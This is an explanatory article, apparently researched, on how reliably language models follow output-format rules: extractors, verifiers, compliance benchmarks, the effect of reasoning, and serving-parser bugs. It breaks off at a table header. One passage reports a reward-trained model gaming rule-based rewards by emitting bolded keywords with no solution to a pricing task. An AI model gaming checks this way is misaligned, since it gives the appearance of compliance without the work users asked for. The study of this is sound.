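# How reliably language models follow format rules for reasoning and final answers

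## What a format rule is and what depends on it

A format rule is an instruction about the form of a language model's output rather than its content, such as which tags to use, how to lay out the text, or where to put the answer. "Reason between these two tags, then give one final answer in a box" is a format rule. A person reading a reply can usually find the answer even when the model breaks a format rule, but much of what models write goes first to a program that searches for the answer only where it was programmed to look. Benchmark scores, the rewards that train reasoning models, and automated systems that chain many model calls together all depend on such programs. The compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy a format rule, therefore affects numbers that people read as measures of reasoning.

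### A typical prompt and four outputs

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on training models that take images as well as text, uses a typical prompt. It tells the model to think first, as an internal monologue inside a pair of think tags, and then adds: "The final answer MUST BE put in \boxed{}." The box is a command from LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* that the makers of AceReason-Nemotron, Qwen3, Magistral and DeepSeek all recommend it for maths questions. Other prompts ask for a pair of answer tags instead of the box, or for both. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) justifies a nearly identical instruction by saying that it encourages the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer and makes extracting the answer more reliable.

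Suppose a crate holds 12 trays of 8 eggs, 5 eggs are broken, and a model must work out how many whole eggs remain. Under the prompt's format rule, the model must put its reasoning in think tags and then give one answer in answer tags. In these invented outputs, words in capitals stand for the tags.

| Case | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Follows the rule | OPEN-THINK 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91. CLOSE-THINK OPEN-ANSWER 91 CLOSE-ANSWER |
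| No closing think tag | OPEN-THINK 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91. OPEN-ANSWER 91 CLOSE-ANSWER |
| Two answers | OPEN-THINK 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91. CLOSE-THINK OPEN-ANSWER 96 CLOSE-ANSWER OPEN-ANSWER 91 CLOSE-ANSWER |
| Answer in prose | OPEN-THINK 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91. CLOSE-THINK There are 91 whole eggs. |

The part between the think tags is the thinking block, and the text inside it is the reasoning trace. Everything after the block is the visible answer. By these definitions, the output with no closing think tag has no visible answer, although a human reader immediately sees 91 in it.

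Whether an output "follows the format" also depends on how the test is written. The program in *Seeing Isn't Enough* accepts any output that runs from an opening think tag through a closing one to a box, whatever comes between or after them, so a second box would pass. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training on many prompt templates at once, counts tags instead. Each required tag earns its share of the score only if it appears exactly once, which penalises a duplicated answer, but the program ignores the order of the tags. Compliance rates from two papers may therefore measure compliance with different rules, even when the prompts look alike.

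Sometimes the prompt itself is unclear about the format. One training template in *LaSeR* (2025) tells the model to put its answer inside answer tags, then states in the next sentence that the answer will be extracted from the box.

### From output to score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and it generates output by adding one token at a time to the sequence so far. Some tokens are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than linguistic content, such as the token that ends generation. A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that a model's software wraps around each message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, emphasizes that the model still receives one long sequence.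 Its example is two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base that use different markers for the user's turn. According to the documentation, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

An extractor searches the model's output for the final answer, usually by working through a list of patterns. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, takes the last box in the output. If there is no box, it takes what follows "final answer", and failing that, what follows "answer". *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a longer list for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its extractor looks for a number after four hash marks, then a box, then the phrase "the answer is", and finally the last standalone number anywhere in the output. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a small language model instead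 of patterns, on the ground that reasoning models frequently deviate from the requested formats.

A verifier then decides whether the extracted answer matches the reference answer. The textbook's code compares the two as strings, so it would mark the correct answer "91.0" wrong if the reference were "91", which is a false negative.

Training uses the same machinery. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and updates make the high-reward outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is often just a verifier's 0 or 1, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, sometimes with a smaller reward for following the required format. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models and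 describes the verifier as exact in mathematics and code. That description is safer for the check itself than for the extraction before it, since a correct answer that the extractor misses gets the same zero as a wrong one.

### Three ways to impose a format

The easiest way to impose a format rule is to state it in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. This works with any model and needs no access to its parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns. They gave worked examples and told the models in capital letters to write nothing outside the answer tags. Qwen3-8B still broke the format in a noticeable share of replies by doing the whole sum inside the answer tags, where only a single integer belonged.

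Developers can also train a model to use the format, often with special tokens for it. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, marks its reasoning with a pair of channel tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a thinking token in the system instruction switches reasoning on, and without that token the model still writes an empty thought channel. A program that checks only for a thinking block would therefore find one whether reasoning was on or off.

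When a format is trained in, the model and its chat template may each write some of the tags. The template described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) writes the opening think tag just before generation starts, so the model only has to close the block. The model's own tokens then contain a closing tag but no opening one, and a test that requires both will wrongly record a failure. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes software that has to handle three conventions: tags that the model writes itself, an opening tag that the prompt supplies, and reasoning in a separate field of the response. The serving software can also fail. The Laguna team found that when several tokens arrived together, an open-source parser silently dropped any text after the token that marked the boundary of the block, which from outside looked exactly like a model misusing its special tokens.

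The strictest method is constrained decoding, which enforces the format during generation by blocking, at each step, any token that would break a given grammar. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a GPT-4o model with this feature matched complex schemas (specifications of the fields an output must have) in 100% of OpenAI's tests, while an older GPT-4 model did so in less than 40%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking, since OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better. In practice, developers combine all these methods, and many add a program that repairs malformed output.

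### Three quantities in one score

A benchmark score looks like one measurement, but it mixes three.

Compliance is whether the output satisfies the format rule. Extractability is whether a particular extractor finds an answer in it. Correctness is whether the answer is right. All four egg outputs reach the right answer, 91, but only one complies. An extractor that falls back on the last number in the text returns 91 for all four. An extractor that reads the first pair of answer tags after the closing think tag returns 91 for the compliant output, 96 for the one with two answers, and nothing for the prose output or the one with no closing tag.

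Extractability therefore depends on both the output and the program that reads it. In an extreme case, Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, used two parsers to score 50 outputs from a small model that classifies security logs. The strict parser searched for a field name spelled with an underscore, but the model wrote the name with a space, so accuracy on threat type came out at 0%. A tolerant parser gave 76% on the same outputs. Accuracy on severity, whose one-word field name both parsers could find, was 58% under both. The space explains the strict parser's 0%, but it may not explain the full 76-point difference, because the tolerant parser also merged fine-grained labels into broad categories.

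An output that a parser can read can still be wrong. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) treats "parser validity" as necessary for dependable automated use but says that it does not measure correctness.

If an output without an extracted answer counts as wrong, then by simple arithmetic:

**measured accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers**

The extraction rate is the share of outputs in which the extractor finds an answer. The identity holds regardless of why extraction fails. Only inferring how good the model is at the task itself requires an assumption about the cause.

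Suppose at first that unreadable outputs are correct as often as readable ones. Hypothetical model X solves 80% of the problems and is readable 98% of the time, while hypothetical model Y solves 85% and is readable 90% of the time.

| Model | Solves | Readable | Measured accuracy if independent | Lowest and highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 80% | 98% | 78.4% | 78% to 80% |
| Y | 85% | 90% | 76.5% | 75% to 85% |

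Y solves more problems correctly than X but ranks below it. Y would need an extraction rate of just over 92% to match X's score. The last column does not assume independence. If all of Y's unreadable outputs were wrong, the format failures would not lower its score, and it would score 85%. If those outputs were all correct, it would score 75%.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of failure go together. In preliminary experiments for *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found that a model that answered in the wrong format was more likely to have become confused before giving its answer. They discarded such answers instead of repairing them. But unreadable output can still lower a model's score substantially. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) scored 36 models on 15 tasks with pattern matching and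 compared the results with judgments of the answers' meaning. On open-form maths, more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs were unparsable, which lowered its accuracy by 29 points and its ranking by about 13 places, even though fewer than half of those outputs can have held a right answer. A limit of 2,048 tokens per output may have cut some of them short.

The identity can also be used to break down a reported improvement. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) describes a fix to how the software generated and routed the outputs of Gemini 3 Flash on 114 test items. The share of outputs that parsed rose from 0.208 to 0.993, and the mean score over all items rose from 0.168 to 0.788. If unparsed items scored zero, dividing each mean by its parsing rate gives about 0.81 before the fix and 0.79 after it, so the model did no better on the outputs that parsed. Almost all of the rise is therefore a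 format gain, the part of a reported improvement that comes from writing answers where the extractor looks.

Researchers disagree on how to handle unreadable outputs. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and replies, counts them as wrong but does not report accuracy gains where fewer than 95% of the baseline outputs parsed, which was the case in 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable outputs from its accuracy figures because its parser failed on only 1.3% of a hand-checked sample, and it attributes those failures to the models. Excluding unreadable outputs means reporting only the second factor of the identity, which in the example above would put Y back ahead of X.

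Whether to count or exclude unparseable replies matters most when models differ in how often they produce them, and the differences can be large. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), where models sorted 38,377 documents into sixteen categories, gpt-oss-20b gave an unparseable reply on 9 documents and Mistral 7B on 2,771. Excluding those replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three percentage points.

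### Small failure rates over many calls

An unreadable output affects only one item on a benchmark, but it can stop an entire pipeline run, where each model call's output becomes the next call's input. If each call succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, all n calls succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% compliance per call, the probability that 100 calls all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which does this calculation for errors of any kind, gives 90.4% for 10 calls and 0.004% for 1,000. Raising the per-call rate to 99.9% increases the probability for 100 calls to 90.5%.

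Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to s. The result is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per call. At 99% per call, a model has an even chance of getting through 69 calls without an error. When p is already close to 100%, an improvement too small to notice on a benchmark therefore multiplies the length of run that a pipeline can sustain.

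Independence is a simplifying assumption that does not hold for real failures. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a thinking mode made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the context, so their error rate rose during the run. Failures may also cluster in particular runs. If one run in a hundred failed at every call and the rest never failed, the average compliance rate would still be 99%, but 99% of runs would finish, more than if failures were independent.

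Retries help a lot if the pipeline detects the failure. If failures are independent, one retry cuts a 1% failure rate to 0.01%, and 100 calls then all succeed about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used resampling and voting among several answers to complete more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Most steps were settled within the first few rounds of sampling, but one took 18, which suggests that some inputs keep causing trouble across repeated attempts.

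## How well models follow format rules in the visible answer, and why they fail

A 100-call pipeline usually breaks if models comply with format rules 99% of the time, but usually finishes if they comply 99.9% of the time. The best-known estimates of compliance come from benchmarks that add rules to ordinary requests and check the visible answer with short programs. In 2025, one model reached 95.9% on the most popular of these, while leading models scored below 50% on a newer benchmark whose rules were less likely to have appeared in their training data.

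### How a program checks a rule

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the older benchmark, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts asks for something ordinary, such as a blog post, and adds one to three rules. The rules come in 25 types that a simple program can check. Some limit the number of words, ban commas or require all capital letters. Others require a title in double angle brackets, an exact closing phrase, or output entirely in JSON (a common data format). To build the prompts, the team attached random rules to base requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

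IFEval is only a rough guide to whether a model will put one answer in a box, because many of its rules are about content, such as mentioning a given keyword, or about length. The rules most similar to the box rule cover JSON, titles, closing phrases and choosing from a list of options.

IFEval has two standards of compliance. Under the strict standard, the program checks the output exactly as the model wrote it, so it rejects some replies that a person would accept. For example, if the rule is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match. Under the loose standard, the program checks eight versions of the reply, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The reply passes if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues warn that this lets some violations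 through, since deleting a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

When another program will read the output, the strict score is usually more relevant. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON. This reply passes the loose check but fails the strict one, and a program that parses the whole reply as JSON will also fail.

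The benchmark also measures success in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual rules that a model follows, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it follows all of them. Suppose a prompt asks for JSON only, in under 100 words, and the model writes short, valid JSON after a one-line greeting. Under strict scoring, the model gets credit for one of the two rules and none for the prompt. Under loose scoring, it gets full credit for both rules and the prompt. In November 2023, GPT-4's four scores ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose). When an IFEval score is reported without naming which of the four measures was used, the same outputs could therefore have scores more than eight points apart.

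### Some rules are much harder than others

Models follow some format rules far more reliably than others, and an average over many rules hides the difference. In *ReFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark, FormatBench, with 24,483 test items across ten tasks, each with its own checking program. They tested GPT-3.5 and a set of open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B followed the format on 97% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 21.6% of items in a captioning task, where it had to split text into lines of at most 42 characters and blocks of at most two lines. On syntactic parsing, where it had to write out a sentence's grammatical structure in a strict notation, it complied 0.2% of the time. GPT-3.5 did better on all three tasks, at 99%, 45.8% and 36.2%. These models are old now, but the spread within a single model is a good reason not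 to predict compliance with one rule from compliance with another.

The ranking of models can also reverse. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the lowest average compliance of the ten models, but 54.5% of the programs it wrote in XDL, a specialised programming language, compiled, compared with 5.5% of GPT-3.5's. Yao and colleagues relate this to a possible trade-off between form and content, since well-formed text can have little to do with the request.

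Training can teach a model to follow a format without making it better at the task. The ReFF method uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when a program finds that an output has the right format and −1 when it doesn't, plus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because a program checks the format, the method needs no human labels. Without any labelled data, it raised Llama 3's compliance on the captioning task from 21.6% to 95.0%, while the score for caption quality went from 47.3 to 46.4. Training with labelled examples as well raised quality to 61.6, but compliance reached only 75.5%.

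### Familiar rules and unfamiliar ones

Since compliance is so easy to train, a high IFEval score might reflect practice on IFEval's 25 rule types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new rule types. They added the rules to requests from real, unreleased conversations, and people checked that each rule made sense for its request. Many leading models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, already scored above 80% on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to a small set of familiar rules.

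The gap between the benchmarks is weak evidence for that by itself, because the IFBench team also deliberately chose hard rules. One rule requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another requires every nth word to be in French. A model trained for neither benchmark would probably still do worse on IFBench.

The training experiments are more convincing. In one, the team trained a model on the same rule types as the test but with a different range of numbers. For a rule such as "at most N sentences", N ran from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better. In another experiment, the team varied how many of IFEval's rule types they included in the training data.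 Including all of them gave the best IFEval score, but the number of rule types affected the IFBench score much less.

A later study found the same pattern in one model but not in another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, trained two small open-weight models on pairs of better and worse replies built from 433 of IFEval's prompts, and kept the other 108 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on the held-out IFEval prompts but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench. Llama-3.1-8B gained 7 points on IFEval and 14 on IFBench, though it started at 80.6% on IFEval and so had less room to improve there. Practice on familiar rules can evidently carry over to new ones, but how much varies a lot between models.

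Pyatkin and colleagues also showed that a model can follow every rule without doing what the user requested. They used RLVR to train an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, rewarding it for each rule it followed. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example of this over-optimisation, the task was to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit, subject to rules about required keywords, highlighting and length. The output was a long string of the required keywords in bold, with no solution.

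Adding a second reward for general quality brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, but it also reduced the IFBench score to 30, less than five points above where the model started. That training run was shorter than usual, which may explain some of the drop in IFBench.

All of these IFBench scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how misleading IFEval had become than of what the newest models can do.

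### Does compliance survive rewording?

Users phrase rules differently from benchmarks. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded each of IFEval's 541 test cases into ten related prompts. Some are rewordings of the original. Some add a rule that doesn't conflict with the original and isn't scored. Others change the task or a number in the rule, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. Under the paper's reliable@10 measure, a model gets credit for a test case only if it passes on all ten prompts.

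All 46 models scored lower on the new measure than on IFEval. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score still fell by 18.3% in relative terms, from 95.9% to about 78%. The score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell by 61.8%. The rankings also changed. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th on IFEval and 7th on the new measure.

Much of the drop is expected because the model has to pass all ten prompts instead of one. A model that passes each prompt with probability 0.959, independently of the others, would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5's 78% is higher, which suggests that its failures cluster in particular test cases. A lower score on ten prompts than on one therefore doesn't prove that rewording causes failures. Showing that would require comparing ten different wordings with ten runs of the same wording.

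A pilot experiment by the same team tested the effect of small changes more directly. They gave Qwen3-8B 48 prompts with word limits, varying each limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten and phrasing it as "at least", "at most" or "around". Many cases that passed with "at most 600" failed with "at most 610", even though the second limit is looser. Some of this may be chance variation between runs, but someone who tested a prompt only at 600 would still have missed the failures at 610.

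When a program can check the rule, a simple remedy is to generate several replies and keep one that passes. This worked best of the approaches Dong and colleagues tried. It lifted Qwen3-4B above Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable open-weight model in their comparison.

### What reasoning does to compliance

Two studies from 2025 found that most of the models they tested followed rules less well when they thought before answering, even though thinking gave them a chance to plan around the rules.

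Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and scored only the answer that followed the reasoning. They used IFEval with loose, instruction-level scoring, and also ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose requirements depend on one another. Every model did worse with reasoning on ComplexBench, and all but one did worse on IFEval. The IFEval losses varied widely:

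| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference is a handful of rules, and it was no larger when the team used the model's built-in thinking mode instead of prompting for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason, scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, although their training also differs in other ways. Prompting for reasoning also adds a format rule, because the model has to keep its reasoning separate from its answer. A small model that mixes them up could lose marks for text that belonged to the reasoning, which might explain part of the large drop for Llama-3-8B.

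Li and colleagues then read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping the whole reply in quotation marks. It also helped with exact wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times or exactly fifteen capitalised words. In one example, the model had to repeat the request and then give a company name in double angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped the repetition when it answered directly but followed both rules when it reasoned.

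Reasoning reduced compliance when the model planned its content at length and then missed a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to add helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language, or a comment after the required closing phrase. These findings suggest that when a model must give a single final answer in tags, reasoning should make it more likely to form the tags correctly, but also more likely to write something after them.

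Of the several remedies the team tried, the most consistent was a separate classifier for each model that predicts whether reasoning will help on a given prompt. It recovered much of the loss, but most models still scored slightly lower on IFEval than they had without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the classifier's results cover only half of the prompts. Still, leaving reasoning off would have been simpler on a benchmark like IFEval.

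In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems ranging from school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one, two or three rules, such as to avoid commas, to answer in Chinese, or to end with the phrase "Any other questions?". They tested 23 reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules on 50.7% of the problems, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so on 43.8%. If each rule is counted separately, these figures rise to 67.1% and 62.8%.

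Compliance was lower on outputs with longer reasoning. This could be because harder problems make models both reason longer and break more rules, and compliance was highest on the easiest set of problems. To separate length from difficulty, Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to end its reasoning. The share of rules it followed on school maths problems declined steadily as they raised the number of these extensions from two to eight. Difficulty can't explain this decline, because the problems stayed the same.

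Li and colleagues, however, found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. The two results may be compatible. Most of the models they tested reasoned only because they were prompted to, on tasks that need little thought, whereas MathIF allowed outputs of up to 16,384 tokens.

### Attention, distance and training

Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the rule. Attention here has a technical meaning. When a model generates a token, it assigns each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The team located the tokens that state the rule and computed the average weight on them, over all the attention components in a layer, while the model wrote its answer. Writing β for this average, they looked at

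**Δβ = β without reasoning − β with reasoning**

Δβ was positive in most cases, meaning that the rule received less attention after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop in attention was larger on prompts where reasoning made compliance worse, particularly in the early and middle layers.

A positive Δβ is close to inevitable, though, because reasoning adds tokens that share the attention. If attention were spread evenly over 200 tokens, each would get a weight of 1/200, and after 2,000 tokens of reasoning each would get 1/2,200, whether or not the model was still using the rule. The difference between cases where reasoning helped and cases where it hurt is more informative, but it is only a correlation. Showing that low attention causes violations would require changing the attention and checking whether compliance changes.

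Fu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, that a long reasoning trace puts too much distance between the rule and the answer. They tried repeating the rule at the end of the reasoning, right before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3% of problems, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The small DeepSeek model's compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7%, and its correctness fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of rules followed hardly changed, from 32.3% to 33.1%, and correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

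The result for Qwen3-32B supports the idea that distance matters, at least for that model. But the intervention also states the rule twice, so repetition alone might explain the result. Comparing it with a prompt that states the rule twice at the start would separate the two effects. Even with the rule right next to the answer, Qwen3-32B broke at least one rule on about 41% of the problems, so distance can't be the main reason for its failures.

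The case for training as a cause seems stronger. Most reasoning models learn from problems where only the correctness of the answer earns a reward, so nothing in that stage of training encourages them to keep following other instructions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways on maths problems and measured how often it then followed all the rules in MathIF:

| Training | All rules followed | Average maths score |
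| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| Imitating another model's reasoning traces | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5% | 24.8 |

The format reward was only 0.1 for including the special tokens around the reasoning, and it is not directly related to commas or closing phrases. Yet it preserved most of this model's original compliance. It did not do so for two Qwen models that specialise in mathematics, whose compliance started below 10%.

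Training with longer reasoning had less effect than the paper's summary implies. Fu and colleagues continued training the small DeepSeek model with output limits of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and describe a consistent decline in compliance as the limit rose. The model followed all the rules on about 80, 69, 71 and 60 of the 420 problems, respectively, compared with 72 before this training. The results at 1,000 and 8,000 tokens differ clearly enough, but compliance did not decline steadily between them.

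If training is the main cause, rewarding models for following rules should remove the penalty for reasoning, and there is some evidence that it does. Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with a chat template that included an instruction to reason first, and it reached 53.7% on IFBench. The chat version, after similar training without that template, reached 45.9%. The starting models and the limits on output length also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The first model had also become poor at almost everything else, scoring 15.3% on GSM8K.

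o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was the only finished product of 2025 that clearly beat these specially trained models on IFBench. GPT-5, which can also reason before it answers, was the most reliable model in the rewording test. It seems that the losses Li, Fu and their colleagues measured came largely from how developers trained the first reasoning models, and that reasoning does not have to cause them.

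### One answer and nothing else

Giving a single final answer in a marked place is a simpler rule than most in these benchmarks, but models still break it, often for reasons that have little to do with forgetting it.

The clearest case comes from the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B typically wrote a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the answer tags. The team counted this as a format failure, along with missing tags. Such failures were fairly rare overall, at around 10% of samples, with Qwen3-8B the main exception.

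The model in that example got the total right and broke only the format rule. The prompt forbade any text outside the tags, and the experiment had turned thinking off, so the model could only write its working inside them. The models needed that working because, without thinking, none that the team tested could reliably handle two additions in one turn. In that harder setting, the rest of the Qwen3 family also wrote working inside the tags, and the habit disappeared almost entirely once the team turned thinking on. For developers, this suggests giving a model somewhere to work before making the format rule stricter. An extractor that takes the last number inside the tags would also have recovered the 90, but it might accept a half-finished calculation.

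A model can also break a format rule because the conversation has filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When Gemma3-12B had to add ten numbers per turn, its failure rate rose sharply to 100% late in the run for this reason. In a table of compliance rates, the model would appear to have stopped following instructions.

In a long conversation, the format of a model's earlier replies can also outweigh an explicit rule. When Sinha and colleagues told models without a built-in thinking mode to reason step by step, the models did so for a few turns and then went back to giving bare answers. The conversation history contained only their previous answers, without the reasoning, and they copied that pattern despite the instruction. The team had to put the reasoning back into the history to keep the models reasoning step by step.

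Sometimes a model uses the required tags or box but puts the wrong kind of content inside. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* asks for boxed answers to 14 kinds of arithmetic task. Sorting needs an ordered list, comparing two numbers needs a symbol, and most of the others need a single number. The benchmark's extractor includes checks that the answer is a solution and not just a repetition of the numbers in the question, since a copied list of inputs could otherwise pass for an attempt at sorting them. Tests that look only for a box can't detect the wrong kind of content inside it.

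It is harder to measure how often models give contradictory answers. The same study reports a manual review of about 5,000 responses, which found that self-contradiction loops were one of four common patterns in long, wasteful reasoning. With larger thinking budgets, models often went back on earlier steps and replaced correct ones with plausible errors. A model that does this inside the thinking block still follows the rule if it then gives one answer. Because only contradictions in the visible answer break the rule, their frequency in the reasoning doesn't tell us how often models break it.

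A checker that allows only one box can't measure this either, because it also rejects harmless repetition, such as a reply to the egg problem that boxes 91 halfway through and again at the end. A checker that collects every boxed answer and rejects a reply only if the answers differ would accept that reply and still catch one that boxes 96 and then 91. The stricter checker makes sense if the next program in a pipeline can handle only one box.

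Models can also spend too much of their reasoning on format rules. Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning traces of Phi-4-reasoning-plus and AceReason-Nemotron on a test where models predict the output of a short Python program and put it between answer tags with no extra words. Both got about 84% right, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus spent many more steps checking its format. In one trace, it reaches the answer, 9, then goes back over the instructions and restates several times how it must write the answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewarded a correct answer only if a program could extract it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with a different reward.

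There is little evidence that the extra checking improves format compliance. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Phi-4-reasoning-plus followed the instruction to box its answer 88.9% of the time, using 6,781 tokens on average. Phi-4, the model it derives from, did so 97.5% of the time with an average of 379 tokens. However, Chen and colleagues observed the checking habit on different tasks, and some of the long outputs may have hit a length limit before the boxed answer.

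## Incomplete and missing thinking blocks

Some outputs have no boxed answer because generation ended inside the thinking block. This can distort comparisons. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese reasoning model, completed only about 23% of its answers when they first ran it and about 95% after they changed its settings.

### How software finds the end of the reasoning

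Many chat templates, like Laguna's, supply the opening think tag, so the model writes only its reasoning, a closing tag and the answer. A parser in the serving software (the program that runs the model and returns its output) then looks for the closing tag and splits the text there. vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, has a separate parser for each model family and returns the reasoning and the visible answer in separate fields, according to its documentation, *Reasoning Outputs*.

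Developers can usually turn thinking off through the template. The Laguna template, for example, then writes only a closing tag so that the model starts with its answer. This changes only the prompt, however, and NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, which documents another serving program, warns that some models may reason anyway.

If the model never writes the closing tag, the result depends on the parser. NVIDIA's documentation describes some parsers that treat everything as reasoning from the first token, and others that require an opening tag in the model's output. Suppose the template supplies the opening tag for the egg problem, and the model runs out of tokens after writing "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 =". The first type of parser puts all of this in the reasoning field and returns an empty answer, so a user sees a blank reply and a scorer has nothing to mark. The second type finds no opening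 tag, because the tag was in the prompt, so it returns the unfinished working as the visible answer. An extractor that takes the last number would then report 5.

The scoring program in *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether reasoning traces are faithful, removes the text between think tags and searches the rest for an answer. If it finds no tags, it searches the whole output. That is sensible for a model that doesn't think, but if the template supplied the opening tag and the model stopped before writing the closing one, the program searches unfinished reasoning for an answer.

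A parser can also fail when the model's output is correctly formatted. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a vLLM parser that, when streaming a reply, checked whether the reasoning had ended by searching the entire prompt for a closing tag. Laguna models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt, so from the second turn onwards the parser could find an old closing tag and treat the new reasoning as part of the visible answer. The Laguna team wrote a replacement that searches only the current turn. A benchmark with one question per conversation would not have revealed the bug.

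### Five causes besides the parser

Serving software normally records a stop reason for each output, which shows whether the model wrote its end-of-sequence token or reached the token limit. The stop reason and the raw text together are enough to distinguish most causes of incomplete or missing thinking blocks.

| Cause | Raw output | Stop reason | Would a higher limit help? |
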